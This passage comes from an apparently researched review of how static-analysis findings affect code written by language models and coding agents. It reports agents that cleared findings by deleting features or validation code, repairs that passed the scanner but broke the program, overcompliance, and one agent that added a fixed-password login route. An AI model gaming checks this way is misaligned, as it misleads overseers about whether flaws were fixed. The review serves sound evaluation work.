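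All seven set-ups were hardly better than chance at distinguishing vulnerable versions from repaired ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.495 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable version has more findings than a randomly chosen repaired one, with ties counting as half. The F1 scores ranged from 0.066 to 0.478, whereas flagging every version would have given 0.67, since half of them were vulnerable.

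Newer releases of CodeQL had more than double the F1 score of the oldest one, but mainly because they reported more findings in both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code. Tang and colleagues give an example from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. CodeQL warned of a possible numerical overflow in the vulnerable version, which counted as a success. It gave the same warning for the repaired version, because the repair made HAProxy reject an empty header but didn't change the flagged line.

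This is a demanding test, since the two versions of a file may differ in only a few lines. A finding that appears in both versions can also be a real flaw that the repair did not address, so the results don't show that most findings were false. They do suggest that the number of findings doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular repair worked, which would be a problem for an assistant that revises its code until the count reaches zero.

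The study also followed individual projects over the years and examined the largest drops in performance. Some flaws went undetected because no rule described them, and others because the analyzer never processed the code. Semgrep reported every run as successful, yet in 79% of cases its output mentioned code it could not parse or rules that timed out. A hook that checks only whether the scan succeeded would treat such a file as clean. The age of the code had no consistent effect across tools. One release of CodeQL did worse on later code, while two releases of Infer did better.

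### Flaws that rules cannot express

Better rules would recover some of the missed flaws. But a general rule has to describe code that is dangerous in any program, and some code is dangerous only because of what a particular program is for. Compare these two lines:

```java
Article a = articles.find(request.getParameter("id"));   // news site
Account b = accounts.find(request.getParameter("id"));   // bank
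```

Each line takes a number from the visitor and fetches the matching record. This is correct on the news site, because anyone may read any article. The bank's line also needs an ownership check, like the earlier balance lookup. The data flows are identical, so a general rule that flags the bank's line would also flag the news site's. Only a rule written for the bank could distinguish them.

Faulty logic is harder still. Suppose an assistant writes this method for transfers between accounts:

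```java
void transfer(Account from, Account to, long cents) {
    if (from.balance() >= cents) {
        from.withdraw(cents);
        to.deposit(cents);
    }
}
```

A customer who enters a negative amount passes the check, since any ordinary balance is greater than a negative number. The method then withdraws the negative amount, which adds money to the customer's account, and takes the same sum from the other account. The code has no dangerous library call and no text that needs cleaning. If the team declared `withdraw` a sink for tainted data, the analyzer would report every transfer, because the amount always comes from a customer. To avoid that, the team would have to specify which comparison makes an amount valid, which it could do only if it had already thought of the flaw.

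Morkonda and colleagues found such gaps when they tested seven assistants on 81 Python tasks designed to provoke 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of these types, and it had no query for three of the six. The six include missing authentication, unrestricted file uploads and SQL injection. CodeQL can detect SQL injection, so the programs may have been free of it. The researchers used GPT-4o to search for all six types instead. A language model can infer from the word "account" that data is private, which a general rule cannot do, but the inference can be wrong.

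### How recall limits the benefit

The benefit of a check depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are insecure, *r* the analyzer's recall, and *f* the share of detected flaws that the model or the developer repairs successfully. The check then removes a fraction *r* × *f* of the insecure suggestions, and if repairs add no new flaws, the insecure share that remains is

*p*(1 − *r* *f*)

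The following illustration uses the flaw rate and CodeQL's recall from Firouzi and Ghafari, along with an assumed repair rate of 80%. An assistant makes 1,000 suggestions:

1. 390 of them are insecure (*p* = 39%).
2. The analyzer detects 133 of these (*r* = 34%).
3. The model repairs 106 of the detected ones (*f* = 80%).
4. 284 insecure suggestions remain, or 28.4%.

The analyzer missed 257 of the remaining 284, and the model failed to repair the other 27. Better repairs would therefore help much less than better detection. The next table keeps the same 1,000 suggestions and varies the analyzer's recall. The lowest value, 5%, is close to the recall analyzers achieved on the SecEvalPlus benchmark, and the others come from the tests above.

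| Recall | Insecure suggestions left if 80% of repairs succeed | Insecure suggestions left if all repairs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 374 | 371 |
| 17.5% (Semgrep, whole applications) | 335 | 322 |
| 34% (CodeQL, short programs) | 284 | 257 |
| 54% (Semgrep, short programs) | 222 | 179 |
| 81% (Kolega.Dev, whole applications) | 137 | 74 |

An analyzer with a recall below 50% cannot halve the number of insecure suggestions, even if the model repairs every flaw the analyzer reports. Adapting the rules to the project may therefore improve security more than making the analyzer faster. In the memory-leak test described earlier, giving CodeQL a list of each project's own functions raised its recall from 6% to 56%.

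The formula leaves out false alarms. On the short programs, Semgrep would wrongly flag about 194 of the 610 secure suggestions. If the model introduced a flaw in 5% of those when rewriting them, about ten more suggestions would be insecure, leaving 232 instead of 222. The formula also assumes that developers accept every suggestion, although they reject some flawed ones on their own.

Recall can also change over time. If models learn to avoid the flaws that analyzers detect most easily, the remaining flaws will be harder to detect, and *r* will fall along with *p*.

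Speed can affect the result indirectly, though it is not part of the formula. An analyzer that saves time by skipping data flows between files will have lower recall. Faster results might raise *f* if models and developers repair more flaws when they learn of them immediately. But with CodeQL's recall of 34%, raising *f* from 80% to 100% would prevent only 27 more insecure suggestions in every 1,000.

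## Does giving the findings to the model during generation make its code safer?

Since 2023, several experiments have measured how well models repair the flaws that an analyzer reports. Most used a repair loop, in which the model writes a whole program, the analyzer checks it, and the model revises it until no findings remain or it reaches a limit. These loops remove most findings. The evidence that they remove most flaws is much weaker, largely because the experiments usually evaluated the repaired code with the same analyzer that guided the repairs.

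### Repair loops

Kim and Noller (2024), in *Codexity*, ran two analyzers, Infer and CppCheck, on C programs that ChatGPT had completed. In one program, the analyzers flagged `scanf("%s", query)`, which copies input of any length into an array of 50 characters. Given this finding, ChatGPT changed `%s` to `%49s`, so the program stops reading before the array overflows. Over 990 completions, the share with a finding fell from 75.9% to 15.9% after at most three repairs. *Codexity* describes this as preventing 60% of vulnerabilities, but 60 is the drop in percentage points. The repairs cleared 79% of the programs initially flagged. They also raised the average time per program from 39 to 83 seconds.

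*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) introduces Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), in which the model reads a report from the Python analyzer Bandit and proposes several solutions before repairing the code. It then tries each solution until Bandit reports nothing. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 470 Python tasks and also counted findings from CodeQL, which was not used in the repairs.

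| What GPT-4 did | Programs with Bandit findings | Programs with CodeQL findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a first draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Looked for security issues in its own draft and fixed them | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Revised the draft using Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Used FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Bandit's report made a large difference when Bandit checked the resulting code, but when CodeQL checked it, GPT-4 did nearly as well without the report. On two smaller sets of tasks, GPT-4 did better without it, with CodeQL findings in 4.7% and 5.8% of programs, compared with 6.7% and 8.3% for FDSP, which uses the report. The researchers ran no functional tests and acknowledge that a repair could have broken a program.

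*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the same tasks and added functional tests. Its loop ran for up to ten rounds and returned findings from Bandit and from Pylint, which checks general code quality. The share of programs with Bandit findings fell from over 40% to between 13% and 15%, depending on how many findings the model received at once. The share that passed the functional tests rose from about 37% to 47%, partly because the loop also returned test errors. In 5% of rounds, the model's revision had more security findings than the previous version.

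One repair from this experiment, simplified here, shows what a count of findings can hide:

```python
# Before: Bandit reports a possible SQL injection
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# After: Bandit reports nothing
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The new version uses a placeholder, like the parameterized query that protects the bank's balance lookup, but here the placeholder stands for a table name. Placeholders can stand only for values, so the database rejects this query every time. Blyth and colleagues correctly present the finding as resolved, but the function no longer counts anything.

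An analyzer has little to report in a program that has lost its main function, so a repair loop can produce code that passes the analyzer but does not work. Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, built a more elaborate loop, training a neural network to alter a graph of the flawed program. The language model then writes a new prompt based on the altered code and generates the program again, until Bandit finds nothing or the loop reaches its limit. They judged functionality mainly by comparing the graphs of the old and new code, and tested the behaviour of only 20 programs, all of which passed. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, later ran PromSec on Python tasks that come with functional and security tests. CodeQL's results classed 98.5% of the programs as secure, but 60% did not run properly, and only 13.3% worked and passed the security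 tests.

### Returning a finding before the program is complete

Lunghi and colleagues set out to measure the effect of the findings themselves, with judges that were independent of the guiding analyzers. They also tried to make the feedback cheaper. Instead of waiting for a complete program, their two methods check the code as the model writes it:

1. The model writes a line. If the code so far is valid Python, Semgrep checks it against a set of 225 security rules.
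2. If Semgrep reports a finding, the controlling software stops the model and deletes the code from a certain point onward.
3. The software adds the finding to the text that the model receives.
4. The model continues from the code that is left.

In the first method, *Comment*, the model has to write a short comment before each block of code, announcing what the block will do. After a finding, the software deletes everything back to the last such comment and inserts a second one containing Semgrep's message. Suppose the model has to read an XML file and imports Python's standard parser, which an attacker can exploit with a specially crafted file:

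```python
# First attempt
# We will now import the XML parser
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET      # Semgrep reports this line

# After the rollback
# We will now import the XML parser
# I will avoid this issue: [Semgrep's message]
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET     # a protected version of the parser
```

The second method, *Steering*, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding to the end of the prompt instead of to the code as a comment. The model receives the name of the rule, the CWE number, Semgrep's message, and a recommendation for fixing that type of problem. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommendation per rule before the experiment. The prompt includes an instruction to follow a recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task.

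If the same finding comes back, the software deletes the whole program so that the model can change an early choice, such as which library to import. After five rollbacks, the software stops checking and lets the model finish. Without this limit, a model that cannot satisfy a rule might never finish a program.

The researchers compared both methods with the unaided model, with PromSec, and with two versions of FDSP, one guided by Bandit and one by Semgrep. They also included Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own program without an analyzer. It serves as a control because a second attempt might improve the code even without an analyzer's findings. Each method had at most five rounds.

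The experiment used three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is newer and larger than both. They wrote only single-file Python programs. None worked as a coding agent, so they could not run their code or read other files before responding to a finding.

### The benchmarks and their judges

Lunghi and colleagues chose three benchmarks that differ in how well findings match real flaws:

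- *RiskyPy* has 73 tasks and should suit an analyzer best. Its creators kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. A language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program works and whether an attacker could exploit it.
- *SecEvalPlus* has 140 tasks covering common types of weakness, many of which have no recognizable pattern in the code. Each task has functional tests and security tests.
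- *BaxBench* asks for the server side of web applications. The researchers used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file. The benchmark runs each application, tests its functions and then attacks it.

The judge on RiskyPy is the least certain of these oracles. Two software engineers labelled 50 of the programs to check its security verdicts, but they agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. It gave the same label as the engineers on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed. The judge is therefore about as consistent with either engineer as one could expect, but security in these tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

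Before testing any feedback, the researchers measured how well findings identified insecure programs. The next table gives the results for the working programs that DeepSeek wrote without help. A program counts as flagged if Semgrep or Bandit reported anything.

| Benchmark | Insecure programs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
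| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers missed almost every insecure program, so even perfect repairs could hardly have changed the outcome. On RiskyPy, they caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only by flagging about 90% of all programs. A flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than any other on RiskyPy, and slightly less likely on BaxBench.

The results for the Qwen models were similar. Recall was 80% to 81% on RiskyPy and just over 5% on SecEvalPlus. On BaxBench it was 41.5% for the larger model. The smaller model produced only 12 working applications, too few for a reliable figure.

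About half of the working RiskyPy programs with findings were secure according to the judge, so giving the model those findings would mean asking it to rewrite sound code.

### Gains for DeepSeek on RiskyPy

The best results came from DeepSeek on RiskyPy. The main measure is the functional and secure rate, which counts only programs that pass both the functionality and security checks.

| Method | Works | Secure | Functional and secure | Output tokens (× baseline) | Time (× baseline) |
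|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine, no analyzer | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 88.6% | 61.6% | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |

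Steering, Self-Refine and the Bandit version of FDSP all had a significantly higher functional and secure rate than the baseline. The other differences in this rate could be due to chance.

Every method also broke some programs. With Steering, the share of programs that worked fell by 14 percentage points, while the share that were both functional and secure rose by 12. A developer who runs a program will probably notice if it fails, but may not notice a security flaw in one that works. Steering reduced the share of tasks with working but insecure programs from about 44% to 18%, and FDSP with Bandit reduced it to 11%, calculated by subtracting the functional and secure rate from the share that works. For a team that tests everything it accepts, this is a larger benefit than the functional and secure rate alone suggests.

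It is less clear that the analyzer caused the improvement. Self-Refine raised the functional and secure rate by 11.0 points without any findings, compared with 11.9 for Steering, so most of the gain may have come from having the model reconsider its code. The findings did greatly reduce the number of tokens needed, since Self-Refine produced more than ten times as many as Steering. The researchers did not test asking for secure code in the first prompt, which would take the least compute.

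The recommendations in Steering may also have helped. The Comment method gave the model only Semgrep's message, and its rate of functional and secure code was 45.7%, below the baseline. The two methods differ in other ways, such as how much code they delete, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendations. But it suggests that a message written for human developers may be a poor instruction for a model.

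### No significant gains elsewhere

None of the methods significantly raised the functional and secure rate for any other combination of model and benchmark. The table leaves out PromSec and the Semgrep version of FDSP.

| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Self-Refine | FDSP with Bandit | Comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
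| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.3% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12.9% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 10.3% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
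| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 38.9% | 37.7% | 2.4% | 38.9% | 28.6% |

Steering made the Qwen models' code on RiskyPy more secure. With the larger model, the share of secure code rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share of working code fell from 82.6% to 62.6%. The net result was a small loss that could be due to chance.

PromSec did worse. Only 1.4% of the smaller Qwen model's programs on RiskyPy worked with it, compared with 72.6% without help. This supports the earlier result from Tessa and colleagues, and here the comparison with the unaided model shows that PromSec caused the drop. The researchers trained PromSec's neural network themselves because its creators had not released a trained version, so the original might have done somewhat better.

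On BaxBench, every statistically significant change was for the worse. Steering cut the share of DeepSeek's applications that were both functional and secure by about ten percentage points, and FDSP with Bandit left almost no working applications.

The three significant gains all occurred on the benchmark where a language model was the judge. On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, where the researchers ran the programs and tested or attacked them, no method had a significant benefit. This difference may be due more to the analyzers than to the judge, since there was little for them to detect on SecEvalPlus and their main finding on BaxBench was misleading. Still, no attack or security test confirmed any of the gains in this study.

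### Why repairs failed

Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written with Steering to the model's unaided version to find out what happened to individual findings. They counted one case for every rule that interrupted a program at least once. The totals for Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek combine three runs.

| Outcome of the finding | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
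| Insecure program became secure and still worked | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Working program broke | 24 | 51 | 32 |
| Finding disappeared, but the program was still insecure | 9 | 20 | 28 |
| Finding remained, or the program was already secure | 60 | 204 | 220 |
| Program did not work to begin with | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 106 | 320 | 354 |

DeepSeek repaired twice as many programs as it broke, while the Qwen models broke far more than they repaired. These counts are approximate because the tests check whole programs rather than individual repairs. The third row includes cases where a model fixed the reported flaw but the program had another one, so it does not show how often a model hid a flaw from the analyzer without fixing it.

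The type of repair explains much of the difference between the models. Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted Steering, and a few of them account for most cases. Fixing a violation of the rule against Python's standard XML parser takes little more than a change of library, as in the example above. DeepSeek solved 30 of its 99 cases and broke 2, while the larger Qwen model solved 9 and broke 6.

Other repairs require the model to restructure the program. Suppose the task is a calculator that accepts typed expressions:

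```python
result = eval(expression)               # works, but runs any Python code
result = ast.literal_eval(expression)   # safe, but rejects "2 * 3"
```

The first line is dangerous because a visitor could type a command instead of a sum. Replacing `eval` with `ast.literal_eval` removes the finding, but that function accepts only plain values, so the calculator can no longer do arithmetic. A proper repair has to interpret the arithmetic itself. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases involving `eval` and broke none, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

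The larger Qwen model had much the same difficulties as the smaller one, despite having five times as many parameters. DeepSeek differs from both in age, size and maker, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. All three models are weaker than the best ones developers use in late 2026. Stronger models may restructure code more reliably, but even DeepSeek broke slightly more programs than it repaired when the rule concerned `subprocess` calls that run commands through the system shell.

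### Overcompliance

The losses on BaxBench have a different cause. Its applications run in isolated containers, so each server must accept connections from outside its container or the tests cannot reach it. In the Python web framework Flask, a program can do this with one setting:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)      # required by the task
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)    # accepts only local connections
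```

Semgrep has a rule against the first line because that line can accidentally expose a server to the network. In BaxBench the exposure is deliberate, so the finding is a false alarm. With Steering, the models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had interrupted a program whose unaided version worked. They did this despite being instructed to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this tendency to follow a finding even when it contradicts the task *overcompliance*.

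The rate of successful attacks can fall because applications stop working. With Steering, successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. If a server accepts only local connections, for example, neither attackers nor customers can reach it from other computers. A developer might not notice the problem until after deployment, because the server still responds normally on the developer's own computer.

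The Comment method avoided the loss on BaxBench, apparently because the comments had little effect on DeepSeek's code. Semgrep flagged 35.3% of the resulting applications, about the same as the 34.1% without feedback.

Models do not always overcomply. Another rule flags web requests to addresses that a program determines while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged call in 53.4% of these cases. But a team can't count on this, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out findings that contradict the task before the model receives them. For instance, the bank could disable the rule about network settings for programs that run in containers. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest letting a model either fix a finding or explain, with reference to the task, why the flagged code is necessary. That could reduce the damage from false alarms, but a model might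 also justify leaving a real flaw in place, so someone would have to check the explanations.

### Code without findings and secure code

The study also shows how misleading the results would have been if the analyzers that guided generation had been used to evaluate the code. For each method, the researchers calculated the change in two measures on RiskyPy: the share of programs that worked and had no findings from Semgrep or Bandit, and the functional and secure rate according to the independent judge. The table gives both changes in percentage points, in that order.

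| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

The gains are significant in all 12 comparisons by the analyzers' measure, but in only two by the judge's, both for DeepSeek. With just 73 tasks, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. However, seven of the judge's 12 estimates are negative, so a consistent benefit across the models is unlikely.

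Lunghi and colleagues warn that a model guided by an analyzer may make flaws less visible without fixing them. Judging by their figures, false alarms seem to account for more of the gap. About half of the flagged programs were secure from the start. When a model rewrites one of these and the finding disappears, the analyzers' measure improves although the program is no safer. Programs that lost the finding but remained insecure made up only 9% to 12% of the total on RiskyPy.

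Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar gap over a longer series of edits. They had GPT-5-Nano change small programs ten times in a row, for instance to add features or improve speed, and tested a gate that rejected any edit for which Semgrep reported new vulnerabilities. With the gate, no program ended with more serious Semgrep findings than it started with. But Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an independent reviewer, found more security defects at the end than at the start in 20.8% of the series, compared with 12.5% without the gate.

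Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan may encourage the model to attempt larger changes. That is speculative, because the percentages correspond to about 20 of 96 series with the gate and 12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A gate that also required the program to pass its tests had a rate of 12.5%, the same as no gate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the gate did harm, and no evidence that it prevented the defects the reviewer was looking for.

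In one example, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database query was still parameterized, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a new flaw. Whether the deletion made the program vulnerable is debatable, since parameters already prevented SQL injection. But the program had lost an additional safeguard, and most analyzers have no rule that compares the new version's checks with the old version's.

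Chen and colleagues addressed this by listing the security-related functions and patterns in a program and rejecting edits that removed them. The share of series with more defects fell to 2.1%. The reviewer counted missing defensive code as a defect, and their method blocks the removal of such code, so this test favours it. The full system also rejected 39% of the model's attempts.

### Tokens, waiting time and data-flow analysis

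Checking during generation uses fewer tokens than revising whole programs because the model rewrites only part of the program after a finding. Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as the unaided model, while the methods that revise whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many. Counting input tokens would widen the gap, since the whole-program methods send the program back to the model in every round.

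Using fewer tokens did not always make Steering faster. Qwen2.5-72B took about 20 seconds to write a RiskyPy program without help and 1.7 times as long with Steering. DeepSeek took only two seconds without help but about 19 with Steering, mostly because of running Semgrep after each line and restarting the model. With DeepSeek, Steering was slower than the Semgrep version of FDSP on all three benchmarks, although it produced fewer tokens on each. Checking every few lines, or only at the end of each function, might be a better compromise for a fast model, but the researchers did not try it.

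An incremental analyzer could shorten part of this delay, but not the time needed to restart the model. It would also have to analyze incomplete programs, which FAIT cannot do.

The researchers excluded CodeQL because it is too slow to run after every line, so they did not test the kind of data-flow analysis that could tell a dangerous `eval` from a harmless one. Such analysis could reduce false alarms and the unnecessary rewrites they cause, and Lunghi and colleagues accept that more precise analysis could change their results. But the calculator would be just as hard to repair, because its expressions do come from visitors.

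## How do coding agents respond to findings on their edits?

The models in the previous experiments wrote single files and could not look at anything else. A coding agent can read the whole project before it responds to a finding, so it may make better repairs. It can also change or delete any file, which gives it more ways to get rid of a finding without fixing the flaw.

### Repairs with and without an external checker

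The most detailed test so far is *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), which used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.1 (from smallest to largest). Each model worked on every pull request five times without help and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the problem and what the repair should achieve, but not a fix.

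The models repaired every defect much more often when they were given the findings. Haiku's success rate rose from 26% of runs without findings to 69% with them, Sonnet's from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%. These rates count only repairs that compiled and kept the feature.

Wynter's company develops and sells CodeAssure. Wynter published the outcome of every run, and the program that scored the repairs did not use the checker, but the same team built both. Agents working alone had to review the whole change and fix any problems, while agents given the checker's findings only had to fix those and got a second session if any remained. Part of the gain may come from the narrower task and the extra session.

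Most of the defects broke project rules rather than creating vulnerabilities. For example, one rule barred storage code from importing code for web pages, and another required a test for every new command. Findings helped most with such rules, which are hard to infer from the code. Agents repaired violations of architecture rules in 37 of 135 runs without findings and 121 with them, regardless of whether the code compiled. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, they repaired it in 44 of 45 runs without findings, though only three pull requests tested visible defects on their own. An agent asked to review its own change might therefore notice an ordinary SQL injection but miss a violation of a bank's rule that ownership must be checked before every balance lookup.

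CodeAssure detected all 31 defects because Wynter had configured it with each project's rules. Recall (*r* in the earlier formula) was therefore 100%, and the study measured the repair rate (*f*). Most security analyzers have much lower recall, so they would provide less benefit. Nine free analyzers, including Semgrep and SonarQube, together found only 8 of the 31 defects, and the Rust compiler and its companion tool Clippy accounted for six of those. The nine analyzers ran without project rules, so the comparison shows the value of such rules more than the quality of CodeAssure. Comments from GitHub Copilot's code reviewer, which had no custom instructions, did not significantly improve the agents' repairs.

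### Clearing a finding by deleting the feature

Suppose the bank asks an agent to add a transaction search, and the agent writes it in a new file that contains a vulnerable query. Deleting the file removes the vulnerability, and the rest of the project still compiles. The number of findings falls from one to zero, as it would after a correct repair.

Agents often did this in Wynter's study, so CodeAssure also reports when a file that the pull request added has been deleted. To measure the effect of this check, Wynter repeated the experiment with it switched off. Each row below covers 125 runs.

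| Model | Help | Defect gone | Repaired, compiles and keeps the feature | Runs that removed the feature | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 38% | 26% | 13 | $0.18 |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 86% | 54% | 19 | $0.37 |
| | Findings and deletion check | 91% | 69% | 7 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | 72% | 46% | 31 | $0.06 |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 97% | 70% | 29 | $0.14 |
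| | Findings and deletion check | 96% | 90% | 2 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | None | 80% | 45% | 44 | $0.91 |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 100% | 85% | 17 | $1.22 |
| | Findings and deletion check | 100% | 93% | 0 | $1.73 |

Counting the remaining findings would measure roughly the same thing as the "defect gone" column. By that measure, the deletion check made no difference to Sonnet, which scored 97% without it and 96% with it. But Sonnet's share of proper repairs rose from 70% to 90%, because it rewrote the code instead of deleting it. Haiku's gain was also statistically significant, while Fable's eight-point gain could be due to chance.

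The deletion check looks only for missing files, so it misses some cases. One Haiku run emptied the file instead of deleting it. Across all the experiments, 21 Python repairs kept the file but removed the function that the pull request had added to validate data. This satisfied the rule against importing code from the wrong layer, but left the data unchecked. A test of the feature could catch such cases. Wynter did not run the projects' own tests, so some of the repairs counted as successful may not work correctly. On the other hand, the agents could probably have corrected many of the Rust and C++ repairs that failed to build if they had had a compiler.

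### Correct changes and incomplete findings

Agents working alone also changed code that had nothing wrong with it. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku made unnecessary code edits in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable did so in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. Agents working with CodeAssure left the code unchanged in all 75 runs, at least partly because they had been told only to fix findings and CodeAssure reported none.

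An agent that stops after fixing the reported findings will miss whatever the analyzer missed. In one pull request, a function gained a required parameter that four existing calls did not supply. CodeAssure reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, although it had solved the whole problem every time without the analyzer. Sonnet and Fable gave the parameter a default value, which repaired all four calls.

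For the smallest model, an incomplete list of findings was worse than no list. This is a concern for security because analyzers often miss more than half of flaws. Wynter suggests telling the agent to look for related problems beyond the reported ones, though the study did not test this. That instruction could also bring back some of the unnecessary edits.

### When the finding contains the fix

A repair is easier if the finding specifies exactly what to write. For example, if an agent requests version 1.26.4 of the NumPy library, YUL, the hook for outdated libraries described earlier, returns the current version number, 2.5.4. YUL also checks every retry, so the agent cannot add the old version by repeating the request.

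Sharma and colleagues report that, without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both did so in all 30 runs that involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds and tests, because they wrote the version from memory. When agents using YUL first chose an outdated version, they switched to the latest release in all but five runs.

Two of the five failures were Opus runs in which YUL did not recognize an unusual way of listing a library. In a third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek dismissed YUL's message as unreliable. YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. It often checked the version and accepted it, but in one run it kept rejecting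 the recommended version as nonexistent.

Opus never expressed this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the message reaches the model. Claude Code labels it as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat hook messages as if the user had sent them. DeepSeek ran in another agent program, OpenCode, which presents the same text as an error from the file-writing tool. The models also differ, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the label. Still, a team that connects its own analyzer to an agent should make clear where the findings come from.

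### Whether flaws build up over many edits

An agent may edit the same code dozens of times, and each edit can make secure code insecure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure C and Java programs ten times each, using four kinds of request, with nobody correcting the code between rounds. After each round, they checked for vulnerabilities with analyzers and by hand but did not give the results to the model.

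The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for better security still led to 38. One database function began with parameterized queries, like the repaired balance lookup. When prompted only to improve the code, GPT-4o removed the parameters by the second round and was building queries by joining strings by the fourth.

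Shukla and colleagues also report that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The programs started with none, so the increase is presumably measured from an early round. The study is small and its model dates from 2024, but Chen and colleagues found the same tendency with 24 other programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the series had more Semgrep findings than at the start. With three newer models, between 4% and 11% ended with a higher number of serious findings. These percentages are not directly comparable because the GPT-4o figure includes minor findings.

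*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang et al., 2025) made a more controlled comparison by giving models the same task either in one request or spread over three, then running functional and security tests on the final program. When the requests added features step by step, the share of Claude Opus 4's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 51.9% to 30.8%. Most of this drop came from programs that no longer worked, as the share that worked but were insecure rose only from 12.7% to 14.7%. Security also worsened, however, because the insecure proportion of working programs rose from about 20% to 32%.

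Evidence from real projects points the same way. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 public web applications that agents had written almost entirely. They traced 210 of them (18%) to two kinds of mistake during later revisions:

- In 110 cases, a protection covered only part of the code. One agent added a key check for a new group of requests but left 11 older request handlers open.
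- In 100 cases, the agent fixed a visible error by weakening a security control. For example, one agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.

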